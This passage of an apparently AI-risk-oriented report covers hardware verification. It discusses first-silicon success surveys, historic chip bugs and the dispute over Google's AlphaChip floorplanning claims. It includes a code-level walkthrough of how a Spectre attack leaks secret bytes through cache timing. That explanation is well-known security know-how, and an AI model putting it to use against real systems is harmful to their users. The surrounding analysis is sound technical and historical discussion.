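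Other companies also use proof, but less widely. Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?* cites a survey in which more than a third of custom chip projects used formal property checking, so most still relied on simulation to check specifications. A few efforts extend proof beyond single units. *COSMIC verification* (Ploix and van der Maas, 2026) presents work on end-to-end proofs for CVA6-CHERI, an open processor design with hardware protection against memory errors.

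### When the checker shares the designer's mistake

One of the errors that Intel's proofs missed arose because the RTL and its formal specification both reused material from an earlier project, and neither included an intended change. The two agreed, so the proof succeeded. Full-chip simulation found the error by comparing the design with a separate model.

Language models can produce both a design and its tests, which makes this risk more common. They can also make separate mistakes in the two. *VHDLSuite* (2026) describes a model that wrote a correct design and a testbench with a wrong expected value. The design failed until the third round of repairs corrected the value, then passed all 132 samples. A system that treated the testbench as correct might have discarded the good design or altered it to match the error. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*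 (2026) reduces the risk of shared mistakes by generating tests from the written specification, without access to the RTL. A misreading of the specification could still affect both the design and the tests.

Arm checked its processors against a specification that came from outside the design team. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* describes a program that translates Arm's architecture manuals into Verilog, which a model checker compares with the processor. Arm applied the method to eight processors and found bugs in all of them that would have been hard to find by simulation. According to Reid's *Limitations of ISA-Formal*, the method does not cover the whole processor, and other teams at Arm verify the remaining parts.

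## How often do the checks fail, and how much human work is needed?

Most new chips need at least one respin. A project has *first-silicon success* if the first chips from the factory are good enough to go into production without a respin. Siemens, which sells EDA software, commissions the industry's main survey of this rate from the Wilson Research Group. According to Siemens' *Part 12*, 24% of projects had first-silicon success in 2022, down from about 30% over the previous 20 years. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts the rate at 5%.

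| Survey edition | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | about 30% | about two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

### What the survey measures

Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs. The 5% refers to the custom-chip group. If all 320 answered the question, about 16 reported success, and the margin of error gives a range of about 3% to 7%. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the fall from 14.4%.

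A change in who answered could explain part of the drop. The 2026 sample includes many people who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Suppose 25% of simpler projects and 3% of accelerator projects succeed the first time. The average would fall from 14% to about 5% if accelerator projects went from half the sample to nine in ten, even if neither kind of project became less successful. The actual change in the mix was probably smaller, since Siemens recruited participants the same way for both editions.

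Comparisons with earlier years are weaker. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the survey recruited from industry lists until 2022, and from 2024 used a sample provider that screened people for relevant experience. It also reports that many participants skipped certain questions in 2024. But Verification Academy's 2024 *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* describes that year's 597 participants as a random sample from several industry lists, which doesn't match the later account.

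Logic and functional errors remain the leading cause of respins. These errors make the circuit compute the wrong thing, so they usually originate in the RTL or the specification. For the 2022 edition, Siemens also lists changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications as common causes of such errors. Analog circuits also cause problems, including on old manufacturing processes. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that by 2024 the share of logic errors was stable or falling, while errors related to yield (the share of manufactured chips that work), reliability, safety and security were rising. The 2026 edition adds firmware, power and timing to the list. Siemens warns that the survey does not establish why the success rate fell.

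A Synopsys executive says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. In the same article, a Cadence manager describes companies that used to make one chip every 18 months and now make four or five a year without hiring to match. A company that expects a respin has less reason to keep searching for errors before the first run, so the first-time success rate partly reflects how much checking teams choose to do.

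Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline was especially large among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. These companies can license much the same software as established chipmakers, so their poorer results suggest that producing a working chip depends heavily on experienced people, although the newcomers may also be attempting unusual designs.

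### Three faults that reached customers

Intel's Pentium processor, introduced in 1993, divided numbers by working out one base-4 digit of the answer at a time. At each step, the circuit used the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor to look up the next digit, from −2 to 2, in a table. It then subtracted that multiple of the divisor and multiplied what was left by four. Five entries in the table should have been 2 but were 0.

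Suppose the remainder is 2.6 times the divisor. The correct digit is 2, which leaves 0.6. If the table gives 0, the circuit subtracts nothing, and the later digits can't make up for the missing 2 because together they add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 and so on, which comes to 2/3. In one well-known example, a Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

The mathematician Thomas Nicely reported the fault in 1994 after getting inconsistent results in his work on prime numbers. Intel estimated that it affected one in nine billion random divisions. A simulation running 1,000 random divisions per second would need about 104 days, on average, to find one, so simulation missed the fault. Intel blamed a script that had dropped the five entries when copying the table into the hardware description. Later step checks could only confirm that the layout matched the incorrect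 description. Comparing every entry with the original table would have caught the error, as would trying to prove that the circuit divides correctly.

Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that researchers published in January 2018, exploited something that processors did on purpose. A processor often guesses which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards their results. But any data they fetched may stay in the *cache*, a small, fast memory, and a program can detect this because reading from the cache takes less time than reading from main memory. Spectre can exploit code such as this:

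```c
if (x < length)
    y = table[list[x] * 4096];
```

An attacker first supplies valid values of `x`, which trains the processor to predict that the condition is true, and then supplies an `x` beyond the end of `list`. Following its prediction, the processor reads a secret byte from beyond the list and uses it to choose which part of `table` to fetch. When the condition turns out to be false, the processor discards `y`. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 possible parts of `table`, and the fast one reveals the secret byte. Meltdown used a similar trick to read the operating system's memory, because many Intel processors let later instructions use forbidden data before acting on the failed permission check.

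This could happen without any check in the pipeline failing. Architecture manuals specified the results of instructions but not how long they took, so a complete proof that a processor matched its manual would have succeeded. To catch the problem, engineers would have had to specify an extra property, for instance that secret data must not affect the timing another program can observe. Researchers had demonstrated cache-timing attacks years earlier, but processor specifications had not ruled them out.

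The third fault appeared in processors based on Zen 5, AMD's 2024 design. Programs use an instruction called RDSEED to get random numbers from the hardware, often for making encryption keys. The processor also sets a flag to show whether it delivered a number or the program should try again. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7055, October 2025* (2025) reports that RDSEED could return 0 too often while the flag signalled success. The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction. TechRadar's *AMD confirms some Zen 5 CPUs have a worrying security flaw* warns that the fault might let attackers reconstruct private keys.

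This kind of fault is easy to miss because 0 is a valid random number. A sound 16-bit generator returns 0 about 15 times in a million calls, so a test has to count the zeros over many calls. The bulletin's description suggests a more direct check, a property requiring the flag to be 1 only when the generator has delivered a number. The gap was therefore probably in specification checking, which either lacked this property or did not test it under the right conditions.

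### How reliable does each part have to be?

Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, and each is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The table shows how this changes with the number of blocks:

| Chance that each block is right | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
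| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a design has ten times as many blocks, each block's error rate must be about ten times lower to keep the same chance that they are all right. For a 90% chance that all 1,000 blocks in a design are right, each can have only about one chance in 9,500 of being wrong. If designers got 90% of the blocks right before anyone checked them, the checks would have to find about 99.9% of the faulty ones to reach that target.

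Three independent checks that each find 90% of the faults would together miss one fault in 1,000. They would miss far more if they shared a blind spot, as Intel's RTL and formal specification did when both left out the same change.

The connections between blocks also have to work. If each of the 1,000 blocks connects to three others, there are 1,500 connections. If each connection is also right with probability 0.999, the chance that everything is right falls from 37% to 8%. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can still fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct, every formal property passes and the software starts up in emulation.

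Real chips have some advantages over this model. Epiphany-V's 1,024 cores share one design, so engineers have to get that design right only once. Blocks that worked in an earlier chip are also less likely to contain errors. Siemens' *Part 8* finds that projects that spend little time on verification typically reuse many such blocks. Many errors are harmless or easy to work around, so a chip can be good enough to sell even if it still contains some.

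### Most of the work is checking

At its busiest, the average project in the 2022 survey had about one verification engineer for every design engineer. For processors, five verification engineers for every design engineer was not unusual. Design engineers also spent 49% of their time on verification, so with equal numbers of the two, about three-quarters of all engineering time went into checking. At five to one, the share was more than nine-tenths if processor designers divided their time in the same way.

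Demand for verification engineers has also grown faster than demand for design engineers. Between 2007 and 2022, the number of verification engineers per project rose by 6.2% a year, or about 2.5-fold in total, while the number of design engineers rose by about 2.7% a year, or about 1.5-fold. Verification engineers spent 47% of their time debugging in 2024, more than on any other task, according to *Verification is eating the schedule*, a blog post from Sigasi, a company that sells design software. A program can report that an output is wrong, but a person has usually had to find out why and decide what to change.

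Companies rarely publish the hours they spend on a chip. NVIDIA said in 2018 that more than 2,000 engineers had worked over four years on Xavier, a processor for self-driving cars with 9 billion transistors, at a cost of $2 billion. If all 2,000 worked on it full time for the four years, that is 8,000 person-years, or about 16 million hours. Epiphany-V has half as many transistors, and Olofsson did most of the work himself in about ten months. Even if his colleagues doubled the labour, the project produced over 2,000 times as many transistors per person-year as Xavier's did.

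That comparison mostly reflects differences between the two projects. Xavier had several kinds of processor on one chip and had to meet safety requirements for cars. Epiphany-V was mostly copies of one core, and Olofsson's account predates its first chips. NVIDIA had reason to advertise a large investment, and its total may include work it reused in other products.

### Why cost estimates disagree

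Widely quoted estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) put the cost of designing a chip at about $50 million for 28 nm and about $540 million for 5 nm. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis also says that companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new design, and that one set of advanced photomasks costs tens of millions.

The IBS estimates describe a large, new commercial design and include software as well as hardware. A company that reuses most of its blocks can spend far less. IBS put the cost of a design at 16 nm, the process used for Epiphany-V, at roughly $100 million, while ten months' salaries for a handful of engineers would come to a few million at most. Epiphany-V was a research chip, though, without the software and support that customers of a commercial processor expect. The estimates are a better guide to what a leading company spends than to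 the minimum cost of a working chip.

### The productivity gap

In 1997, the industry consortium Sematech warned that manufacturing was improving faster than design. *Out of the Verification Crisis* (Foster, 2021) reports that Sematech put annual productivity growth at 40% for manufacturing and 20% for design. At those rates, the ratio of transistors a factory could supply to transistors a designer could use would double every four and a half years. After ten years, a company would need almost five times as many designers to fill its chips. The industry's official technology roadmap repeated the concern in 1999.

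Several changes kept the gap manageable. Designers reused more blocks, licensed others and filled much of the extra space with memory. Better synthesis and layout programs also let each engineer handle more gates. For checking, Verification Academy's *Breaking the Bottleneck* credits formal methods and *constrained-random* testing, in which a program generates random inputs within limits that engineers set. Semiconductor Engineering says such methods stabilised the gap "to some extent". Verification teams also grew, which shows that companies closed part of the gap by hiring.

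Harry Foster, who runs the survey at Siemens, now describes a second productivity gap. The new difficulties include packages that join several pieces of silicon, software that changes faster than the hardware it runs on, and a shortage of engineers. Earlier automation saved enough work on each block to let teams attempt larger chips, which had more interactions for people to check.

### Why the industry could live with these failures

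The industry could often fix a fault after the chips had been sold. Many processor instructions run as *microcode*, small internal programs that the manufacturer can update. AMD released mitigations for the RDSEED fault, and NIST's *CVE-2025-68313* describes a Linux fix that checks whether the processor has the necessary microcode. AMD also advised programmers to use the 64-bit form of the instruction, which did not have the fault. Developers changed operating systems and compilers to protect against Spectre and Meltdown, and some of these changes slowed computers down. The original Pentium could not receive microcode updates, and Intel took a charge of $475 million, mainly to replace chips. Its next major design, the Pentium Pro, accepted microcode updates.

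Companies can also disable a faulty part. In 2014, Intel found an error in a new feature that helped programs coordinate their use of memory, and issued a microcode update that turned the feature off. The processors still worked without it.

Manufacturing faults are easier to handle than design errors because they affect individual copies. Spare copies can make up for them, but not for a design error, which every copy shares. If each of 1,024 manufactured cores works with probability 0.999, all of them work in only about 36% of chips. If the customer can accept up to four broken cores, more than 99% of chips are usable. NVIDIA's H100 processor follows this approach, with 132 of its 144 streaming multiprocessors enabled.

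If a chip has a fault in the silicon that no update can hide, the company can change the design and manufacture it again. NVIDIA did this with Blackwell, its 2024 AI processor. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had changed the GPU's mask to improve the yield, the share of copies that work. In HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*, chief executive Jensen Huang says that the chip worked but that a design flaw, which he calls entirely NVIDIA's fault, kept the yield low. Checking the shapes and the logic before manufacture does not establish how many copies will work. NVIDIA had customers waiting and could afford the correction. It still planned to ship Blackwell that year, although a press report had predicted a delay of three months or more.

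Each of these remedies works only if someone notices the fault in time. Intel's processors had the weakness behind Meltdown for about two decades before researchers published it. Such a delay would be much more serious for tasks that allow no second try, which this report discusses later.

Engineers also had decades to learn from their mistakes, from Conway's design rules in the 1970s to Intel's latest proofs in the 2020s. For most of that time, more than half of projects still needed a respin. Better methods let engineers attempt much larger chips but did not make them reliably succeed on the first try. A respin adds months to a project, so a group working at the chip industry's pace could correct only a few mistakes in the two years or less that Yudkowsky allows.

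## What did Google claim for floorplanning by reinforcement learning?

In 2020, when floorplanning was one of the slow, manual parts of chip design, researchers at Google announced a program that could place the macros of a block in under six hours. They trained it with *reinforcement learning* (RL), which rewards a program based on the results of its choices. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described it in a preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and then in a Nature article, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). Google has used the method on its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its chips for AI work.

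### Why people still placed the macros

A TPU block has millions of standard cells and at most a few hundred macros. Programs had long placed the cells, because each is small enough for an analytical placer to treat as a point with little error. A macro covers far more area, so cells and many wires have to go around it.

In the Nature article, Mirhoseini and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to put 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 squares, while the board game Go has about 10³⁶⁰ positions. The number of arrangements alone doesn't explain why people did this work, since there are even more ways to arrange millions of cells.

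The effects of a macro's position also appear late. Engineers can't tell whether a floorplan is good enough until the tools have placed the cells and estimated the wires, which can take 72 hours. At that rate, an engineer who waits for each result before trying the next floorplan can test about ten a month, and it takes experience to choose ten worth testing.

### How the program lays out a block

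Conventional tools prepare the problem. A commercial program synthesizes the netlist, taking the block's outline and pin positions into account, and another program groups the millions of cells into a few thousand clusters. The researchers' software divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 rows by 30 columns. The RL program then uses neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers that training sets:

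1. A *graph neural network* reads the netlist. It gives every macro and cluster a list of 32 numbers, based on its type, size and position. It computes a list for each connection from the two parts at its ends, then updates each part from the average of its connections. Each repetition brings in information from one step further along the wires.
2. A second network, the *policy*, uses these lists to give every grid square a probability for the next macro, starting with the largest. The program rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or raise the density above 60%. It then draws one of the remaining squares at random, according to the probabilities.
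3. Once every macro has a position, a conventional method places the clusters. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected parts together, and adds a force that pushes overlapping parts apart.
4. The program scores the finished layout and uses the score to adjust the networks.

The score, or reward, is a proxy cost with a minus sign:

```
reward = - wirelength
         - 0.01 × congestion
         - 0.01 × density
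```

Wirelength is a scaled version of HPWL. To estimate congestion, the program gives each net a simple fixed route, compares the wires in each square with the room available, and averages the worst 10% of the results. Density measures how full the squares are.

The preprint's reward left out the density term, so the total cost is easy to calculate. On one TPU block, the RL program reached a wirelength of 0.047 and a congestion of 0.87, for a total cost of 0.047 + 0.0087 = 0.0557. Simulated annealing reached 0.048 and 1.21, for a total of 0.0601. Most of the difference came from congestion, despite its weight of only 0.01, because the congestion figures were about 20 times as large as the wirelength figures.

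The program receives no reward until the layout is complete, so it has no direct information about which of several hundred choices were good. A third network predicts the final reward from a partial layout. If the finished layout scores better than predicted, training makes the choices that led to it more probable. Training also limits the size of each change, so one lucky layout has little effect.

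Training takes tens of thousands of layouts. If each evaluation took 72 hours, evaluating 10,000 layouts one after another would take 82 years. The method therefore depends on a score that a computer can calculate in about a millisecond and that gives some indication of the finished block's quality.

### Practice on earlier blocks

Analytical placers start afresh on every block. Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that their program, in contrast, became faster and better with experience.

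Google's researchers first trained the graph neural network to predict the rewards of 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks. The layouts came from earlier RL runs and ranged from poor to good. This taught the network to pick out features of a netlist that affect the reward. In *pre-training*, they trained the whole program for 48 hours on placing up to 20 blocks. In *fine-tuning*, they trained it on the new block itself. The pre-trained program can also lay out a new block in less than a second without fine-tuning.

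A program trained from scratch for 24 hours produced worse layouts than a pre-trained one fine-tuned for 12 hours. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained program settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner. Results also improved with more practice blocks, from 2 to 5 to 20. With only two, the program adapted too closely to them and soon did worse on a block it hadn't seen. All these comparisons used the proxy cost, so they show that the program got better at its own score.

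The program also found a layout that no one had specified. The blog post *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) describes how the pre-trained program put the macros near the edges of a block and left a space in the middle for the cells. A program without pre-training found the same arrangement only after many hours. With the macros in a ring like this, one TPU block needed 55.42 metres of wire, about 3% less than the 57.07 metres in the engineers' layout.

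### The comparison with engineers

The main test in the Nature article used five TPU blocks that the program had not trained on. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared its layouts with the engineers' layouts from the previous TPU and with those from RePlAce, an analytical placer that treats components as electric charges. A commercial tool then placed the standard cells and measured the results. Each table entry lists the figures for RePlAce, the engineers and the RL program, in that order, and lower figures are better.

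| Block | Worst timing miss (ps) | Sum of timing misses (ns) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 / 136 / 84 | 233.7 / 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.70 / 3.74 / 3.59 | 52.14 / 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 97 / 75 / 59 | 6.6 / 98.1 / 170 | 3.52 / 3.56 / 3.13 | 61.07 / 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 193 / 18 / 11 | 3.9 / 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.36 / 1.42 / 1.38 | 18.84 / 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 58 / 52 | 11.2 / 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.21 / 2.17 / 2.21 | 27.37 / 29.16 / 28.50 |
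| 5 | 156 / 107 / 68 | 254.6 / 97.2 / 141.0 | 3.24 / 3.23 / 3.28 | 31.83 / 37.99 / 36.59 |

The RL program had the smallest worst timing miss on every block, but its misses added up to more than the engineers' on blocks 2, 3 and 5. Its largest savings were on block 2, where its layout used 12% less power and 16% less area than the engineers'. On the other four blocks, area differed by less than 1%, and power and wirelength by about 4% at most. Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed layouts "superior or comparable" to the engineers' in all key measures. The table supports "comparable" for most of them, with the sum of timing misses as the main exception.

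RePlAce had the shortest wires on three of the five blocks, but its worst timing miss was larger than the RL program's on all five. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, later design stages can't repair a block if its worst miss is well above 150 ps or if its wires overfill the available space by more than 1%. By this standard, RePlAce's layouts of blocks 1, 2 and 3 were unusable. The preprint had put the timing limit at about 100 ps, which the engineers' own layout of block 1 exceeded.

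Mirhoseini and colleagues ran RePlAce themselves, mostly with its default settings and without its option to optimize timing. The TPU team supplied the figures for the engineers' layouts and may have used a slightly different version of the commercial tool.

They also compared the RL program with simulated annealing on the proxy cost. They ran 80 versions of the annealer for 18 hours and kept the best result for each block. On average, the annealer's layouts had 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than the RL program's.

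### What the six hours include

The six-hour limit applies to fine-tuning on 16 GPUs and 160 ordinary processors. It excludes pre-training, which took another two days but which Google could reuse for many blocks. It also excludes the time the commercial tool takes to place the cells. When Google first used the method for a product, the whole placement process took eight hours on average, because simulated annealing made some final adjustments.

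The length of the human work is less certain. The preprint gives several weeks per block. The main text of the Nature article gives months, but one of its captions gives several weeks for the engineers' version of a TPU block. Even if the engineers took only several weeks, the program would be dozens of times faster.

### Google's claims of use

Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2021 that Google had used the program's floorplans in the tape-out of a recent TPU. In 2024 the company published an addendum to the article, named the system AlphaChip and released a version pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman" and reports that Google had used them in three generations of TPU.

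According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU. Seven more went into Axion, Google's general-purpose processor for data centres. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that the wires were on average 3.2% shorter than in the engineers' layouts for v5e and 6.2% shorter for Trillium. These averages don't measure timing, and in the tests on ariane133 described earlier, the layout with the shortest wires was one of the slowest.

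Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked layouts without knowing who or what had made them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. The RL program beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won 15, lost 1 and tied 4. It also came first more often than the human experts. This is better evidence than the proxy scores because the judges looked at the final measures. But Google didn't publish the measurements, and Goldie and colleagues say the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons.

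The layouts' use in products is also evidence of their quality. Goldie and colleagues write that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after they scored better than the experts' layouts. The team had little reason to accept bad floorplans for an expensive chip, so the rise from 10 layouts to 25 suggests that they were at least good enough. It doesn't show how they would compare with layouts from the best commercial tools of the same year.

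MediaTek, which designs phone chips, is the main outside user Google names. In a statement that Google DeepMind published, MediaTek says it extended the technique and combined it with "the industry's best practices", so AlphaChip's own contribution is unclear.

In 2026, Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares*, citing TechCrunch, raised the count to four TPU generations but did not give the number of blocks the fourth included. The article is about Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded in late 2025. They say its software optimizes a whole chip at once instead of handling dozens of blocks separately, and produces wavy layouts, which they promise to describe in more detail later.

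### What would be left for people?

If Google's account is right, a narrow tool took over a step that had needed expert judgement. It trained on netlists and learned from its own layouts rather than by imitating experts. This would support the idea that tools can take over some of the skill of chip designers without having goals of their own.

People were still responsible for the architecture and the RTL, and they chose which layouts to accept. In the first production use, the program's work ended once the cells were placed, and another company handled the clock tree and detailed routing.

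People also set the weights in the reward, as they do for other placers. When Mirhoseini and colleagues varied the congestion weight on block 1, raising it reduced congestion up to a point but lengthened the wires. They found the best balance at 0.1, ten times the weight in their main experiments.

Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that the industry is adopting AI where problems are structured and "evaluators are robust". Floorplanning fits this description because a separate tool measures the finished block and because a bad floorplan wastes only engineers' time.

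Mirhoseini and colleagues expected to save thousands of hours of labour on each new generation of TPU, which is modest compared with a whole project. Even 10,000 hours would be less than a thousandth of the roughly 16 million that NVIDIA's figures imply for Xavier, though the two chips are very different. Faster floorplanning could matter more to the architects, who can compare only a few architectures if each takes months to evaluate. A program that lays out a block in a second would let them test many more, at least roughly.

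Mirhoseini and colleagues also hoped that better chips would speed up AI, which would then help design better chips. This speedup is a disadvantage for people who want to use narrow tools to end the acute risk period, because the same tools would help other groups reach dangerous AI sooner.

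## Why is the floorplanning claim still disputed?

The dispute is about whether AlphaChip's layouts are better than those from human experts, simulated annealing, academic placers such as RePlAce and commercial software, not whether AlphaChip can produce layouts that work. Nobody outside Google can try another placer on the five TPU blocks in the Nature article, because Google has not released their netlists. Critics have therefore rebuilt the method and tested it on other chips, but Google's researchers reply that the critics rebuilt it badly.

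### The study Google did not publish

The dispute began inside Google. A group of researchers that included Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineer, wrote a draft called *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*. A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare with a new one, and a weak baseline makes the new method look good. According to *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025), the draft claimed that a properly implemented annealer beat Google's program.

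The changes to the annealer were simple. The Nature article's version could swap two macros, shift one or mirror it. The draft's version could also move a macro elsewhere and shuffle several. It started from sensible arrangements, with the macros either spiralling around the edge of the block or packed from one corner.

Google's reviewers rejected the draft in February 2022. Goldie and colleagues quote the review committee's finding that the draft's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". The committee also noted that another team had reproduced AlphaChip's original results, which cast doubt on the draft's much worse results for the same method. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee short scripts with which the RL program beat the draft's annealer.

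Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued for wrongful dismissal. According to Communications of the ACM (2023), his amended complaint of February 2023 alleged that flaws in the method had biased the comparison towards RL, and that a fair comparison gave "decidedly mixed" results. He also called Google's claims fraudulent and linked them to efforts to sell its software. Google's side cites a company investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee suspected fraud but admitted he had no evidence of it.

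In July 2023, a California judge let Chatterjee's lawsuit go ahead, ruling that he had plausibly alleged retaliation. The ruling did not address the quality of the layouts. The investigator's statement does not settle that question either, since a tool can be worse than its developers claim without anyone committing fraud. Both the draft and the committee's review relied on Google's internal code, so outsiders cannot tell which set of RL results was right.

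### The 2023 assessment

In January 2022, Google published code for the method under the name Circuit Training. The part that places the clusters of cells and the part that calculates the proxy cost came only as compiled programs, which others could run but not read. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, worked out what these parts did and wrote open versions. They published their results in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023).

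Kahng reviewed the Nature article before publication and wrote an admiring commentary to go with it. He expected the industry to try to replicate the work, and his own group became the main one to try.

The group's main tests used three open-source designs: Ariane, with 133 macros; BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220; and MemPool Group, part of a many-core processor, with 324. The group laid out each design for 45 nm and 12 nm processes. They trained the RL program from scratch on each one and compared it with RePlAce, human experts, Cadence's commercial macro placer, NVIDIA's AutoDMP and 320 annealers that ran in parallel for 12.5 hours. Human experts and annealing beat the RL program in most cases.

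The method was also slow. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who became its most outspoken critic, used the group's data to compare running times. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in *Communications of the ACM*, reports his figures of 32.31 hours for Google's program, 12.5 hours for annealing and three minutes for Cadence's placer.

In the same article, Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, compares wirelength on 18 chips. On average, annealing used 17% more wire than RePlAce, and Google's method used 35% more. Madden said the gap matched the findings in the leaked Google draft. But wirelength is only a proxy, and his figure for Google's method came from the San Diego group's runs.

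Goldie and Mirhoseini replied in March 2023 that the group had tested the program without pre-training, and that two of the rival placers did not exist when they released their own preprint. They later added that even this weakened version had beaten RePlAce, which produced no layout in two of the six main tests.

### *Nature* investigates

Markov (June 2023) combined the two critical studies in *The False Dawn* and concluded that Google's method was worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software, and slower too. He also noted that no RL method had finished in the top five of an open research contest that year. However, the contest tested only the methods that people entered, which may not have included Google's own version.

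Markov's analysis contained no new experiments, and Goldie and colleagues revealed that he had co-written the unpublished Google draft without disclosing it. The first version's abstract called the two studies "independent", which Markov later changed to "separate". Goldie and colleagues also say that he did not disclose his senior post at Synopsys, which sells competing software. These omissions do not affect the San Diego data, but they mean that readers should not treat Markov as a neutral judge of two outside studies.

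*Nature* added a note to Google's article on 20 September 2023, warning that its performance claims were in question. The next day, the journal withdrew Kahng's commentary because he had changed his assessment after publication, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported. Google said it stood by the results.

According to Goldie and colleagues, the review ended in April 2024, entirely in Google's favour. They quote a private message from a *Nature* editor saying there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum with more detail about the method. The journal did not publish the data behind its judgement, so outsiders could not use them to compare the tools.

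Markov published a revised article, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, two months later in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* quotes his view that "none of the major concerns" had been answered. He also suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts in TPUs to support its research. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd because the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project. They are probably right, but Google's use of the layouts in TPUs shows only that the layouts were good enough. In 2026, Markov's article carried an expression of concern from the ACM, which was investigating his disclosures.

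In November 2024, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean argued mainly against the 2023 assessment, saying its tests had not run the method as the Nature article described it. Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests with these objections in mind. Their first study had not been peer reviewed, but the new one passed peer review in December 2025.

| | Nature article | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment |
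|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released version, plus the group's own runs |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Collectors (programs that generate practice layouts) | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Training rounds per chip | Not comparable | 200 | 400 |
| Manufacturing processes | 7 nm or finer | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

### Pre-training

Google says the main advantage of its method is that it learns from earlier blocks. The San Diego group's 2023 tests left out this pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go program, on a version that had never seen a game. The San Diego group had already said it couldn't repeat the pre-training because Google had released neither the 20 TPU blocks nor the code for it. Goldie and colleagues said that pre-training only meant running the released code on several blocks.

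Google's own documents made the omission of pre-training look less serious. In January 2022, Google stated in its instructions for Ariane that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than the published ones, which had used pre-training. The Nature article showed that pre-training improved the proxy cost and saved time, but did not show that it improved the finished block.

Cheng and colleagues took the pre-trained AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024 and fine-tuned it on each of their test chips. Pre-training often helped. On BlackParrot at 45 nm, the finished layout needed 33.2 metres of wire, compared with 47.8 after training from scratch. The pre-trained program also produced a layout of MemPool Group at 7 nm, where training from scratch failed. But on BlackParrot, the annealer's layout needed only 28.9 metres of wire, and the layout from Cadence's placer needed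 23.1.

Google was therefore right that the first assessment had left out a useful step, pre-training. But the lack of pre-training does not explain why AlphaChip lost on BlackParrot, because Google's own pre-trained version lost there too. Pre-training might help more on TPU blocks, which may resemble the pre-training blocks more closely than BlackParrot does, but only Google has the data to check.

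### Training length

A program has *converged* when further training stops improving its results. Goldie and colleagues examined the training records the San Diego group had published for four test cases and concluded that none had converged. Two runs were still improving when they stopped, and the other two had gone wrong partway through.

Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip for 400 rounds, twice the 200 that Google's instructions suggest, and reported the best result from any round. If a run on one of the larger chips failed, they tried up to two more times. AlphaChip still did not beat the best of the other methods on most tests, so stopping too early probably does not explain its results in the runs that converged.

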